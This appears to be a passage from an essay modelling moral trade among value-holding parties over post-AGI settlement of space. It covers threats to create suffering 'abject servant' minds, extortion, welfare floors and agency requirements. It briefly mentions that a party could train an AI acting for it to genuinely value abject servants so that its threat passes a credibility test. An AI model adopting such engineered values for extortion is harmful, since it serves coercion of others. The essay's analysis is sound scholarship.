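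Pelc argues that moral traders generally have reason to misrepresent their beliefs and break their promises, and that these are serious obstacles to trade. Before the 2024 presidential election, he surveyed about 4,300 Americans on trades such as a Democrat and a Republican both giving to a neutral cause instead of to their parties. Large majorities were open to such trades. Respondents' main practical worry was whether the other side would be honest, followed by discomfort at putting a price on beliefs. People with stronger views were less willing to trade, and consequentialists were more willing than people who thought in terms of duties.

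These results may not apply to bargains about other galaxies, but they suggest that a cosmic welfare bargain would appeal most to hedonists and least to the critics with the strongest convictions. In the model, the autonomy party has by far the most to gain from a deal, so its members' reluctance would mostly harm their own cause.

### Threats to build servants

The hedonist doesn't need to lie if he can make a failure to agree worse for his opponents. When he says he will build ordinary servants if the talks fail, he is only describing what he would do anyway. But suppose he invents an abject servant, which grovels before its owner and despises itself. Its happiness is 9.9, slightly less than an ordinary servant's, and the autonomy party really does score it at −50. He announces that unless he gets his way, he will fill his 50 units with abject servants.

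The hedonist would lose only 5 units of happiness by carrying out the threat, but autonomy value without a deal would then be −2,200. With this new disagreement point, Nash's formula gives a deal in which all 80 minds become ordinary servants and the autonomy party gets −400. That is better than −2,200, but if the hedonist had been unable to make the threat, the autonomy party could have refused a deal and got 50.

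A false claim of horror changed the result by about one servant, whereas a real threat changes it by 72, because the false claim applied to the servants in the agreement as well as to those the hedonist would build without one. The abject servants are not part of the agreement, so the hedonist never has to build any if the threat works.

Moorhouse and MacAskill regard threats as one of the main dangers for moral trade, though they say they haven't studied them in much depth. In their example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about animals, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

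When someone carries out a threat, the damage depends on how heavily we weigh bad things against good ones. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) gives the example of a future in which people devote 1 per cent of all resources to threats that are as bad as possible. If bad things count only as much as good ones, the future loses about 2 per cent of its value. If they count a hundred times as much, the 1 per cent outweighs everything good in the other 99.

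Suffering-focused people have the most to fear from extortion. In the model, the agreement on happy agents reduces expected suffering by 9.2 units, but creating one severely suffering mind would add 10. An extortionist would need only one unit of resources to threaten more harm than the whole agreement prevents. The suffering-focused party should therefore care more about a ban on threats than about which minds the others create.

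It may be hard to define objectively what such a ban should cover. MacAskill notes that existing laws against blackmail and duress still leave room for threats that would destroy a great deal of value. One test is whether the hedonist would build abject servants if nobody could offer him anything to stop. He wouldn't, since ordinary servants are happier, so negotiators could ignore his threat to build them and measure gains from what each party would have done if no bargain had been possible. But he could try to pass the test by training himself, or an AI that acted for him, to like abject servants for their own sake. MacAskill's summary of the essay warns that some groups might modify themselves in this way.

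The negotiators might choose a different disagreement point, such as a rule that nobody may settle any territory until everyone agrees. This would stop the hedonist from threatening to build anything. But the suffering-focused party would then have no reason to agree to anything, because an empty universe contains no suffering and even the best agreement in the model adds some. That party controls only a fifth of the resources, but it could stop everyone else from settling any territory.

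### One floor everywhere, or separate regions

The parties could agree on general rules instead of particular minds. They might let each region make its own rules, or adopt minimum standards that apply everywhere. The table compares five options, all but the first of which require safeguards for all minds. The agency requirement sets a minimum autonomy value of 9, and the welfare floor sets a minimum of 9 units of happiness. Each party chooses its favourite design among those the rules allow.

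| Rules | Happiness | Autonomy value | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regions, no common rules | 680 | 50 | 14 |
| Separate regions, safeguards everywhere | 680 | 50 | 2.8 |
| Agency requirement everywhere | 630 | 750 | 4.8 |
| Welfare floor everywhere | 770 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Agency requirement and welfare floor everywhere | 720 | 720 | 4.8 |

Separate regions without common rules are the same as no deal. They give an autonomy party that counts only its own minds its full 300, but they achieve nothing for a party that cares about every servant.

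An agency requirement alone stops the hedonist from building servants, so he builds happy agents instead. But the autonomy party goes on building its favourite minds, which have only 6 units of happiness each, so the hedonist ends up with 630 and would rather have no deal. Under a welfare floor alone, the hedonist keeps his servants, which easily pass, but the autonomy party has to give up its favourite minds because they are too unhappy. It ends up with 20, less than the 50 it would get without a deal. Both sides prefer a deal to no deal only if it includes both rules. Critics who want agency requirements for every mind would therefore have to accept a welfare floor in their own region, even though it excludes the minds they value most.

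The outcome also depends on the voting rule. If each party can veto a proposal, neither the welfare floor nor the agency requirement can pass alone. If two votes out of three are enough, the hedonist and the suffering-focused party can impose the welfare floor without the agency requirement, because the hedonist prefers 770 to 720 and the suffering-focused party prefers 2.8 to 4.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly fear that majorities will ban what only a minority values, just as most rich countries criminalise psychedelic drugs, which a minority of people value highly. A universal welfare floor could protect minds from neglect but also forbid the lives that some people consider the best.

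Safeguards are much easier to agree on than either floor. In the model they have no drawbacks, so the hedonist and the autonomy party have no reason to refuse them. If they reduced each servant's happiness by, say, 0.2 units, the hedonist would lose 10 units and want compensation. The suffering-focused party could provide it by allowing two happy agents in its territory, which it would otherwise keep empty. That would add 18 units of happiness and 18 of autonomy value, but only 0.12 of expected suffering.

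When many groups each care a little about a minimum agency requirement, it may not be worthwhile for any of them to support it alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose there are ten groups, each of which can protect the minds in one region by giving up 1 unit of resources, and each group values every protected region at 0.3 units. A group that acts alone gives up 1 unit and gains 0.3, so it won't act. If all ten act, each gives up 1 unit and gains 3. But only people who care about minds outside their own region have this reason to contribute.

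Countries already make agreements like this. Pelc suggests that when rich countries insist on labour standards in trade deals, they are partly making a moral trade, offering market access in return for conduct closer to their own citizens' beliefs. Critics of servitude could similarly offer to trade only with regions that met their agency requirements. But this would give them little influence over distant galaxies, where, as MacAskill points out, it may be cheaper to produce things locally than to ship them across cosmic distances. He mostly imagines the parties bargaining before they settle space widely, using claims to resources that nobody has reached yet. If he is right, critics who want a minimum standard everywhere should negotiate it early, because once the settlers have left, they will need nothing that the critics can withhold.

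The alternative to separate regions is a common authority that could enforce a floor everywhere. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggested that having even two different systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. A commenter called OscarD replied that it might equally lead to war, threats and wasteful competition for resources, and that he would prefer the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together. Such an authority could stop the hedonist from threatening to build abject servants. But it could also impose the welfare floor without the agency requirement, and the autonomy party would then have no region of its own in which to build anything else. The autonomy party would therefore want a veto over the authority's rules before accepting it.
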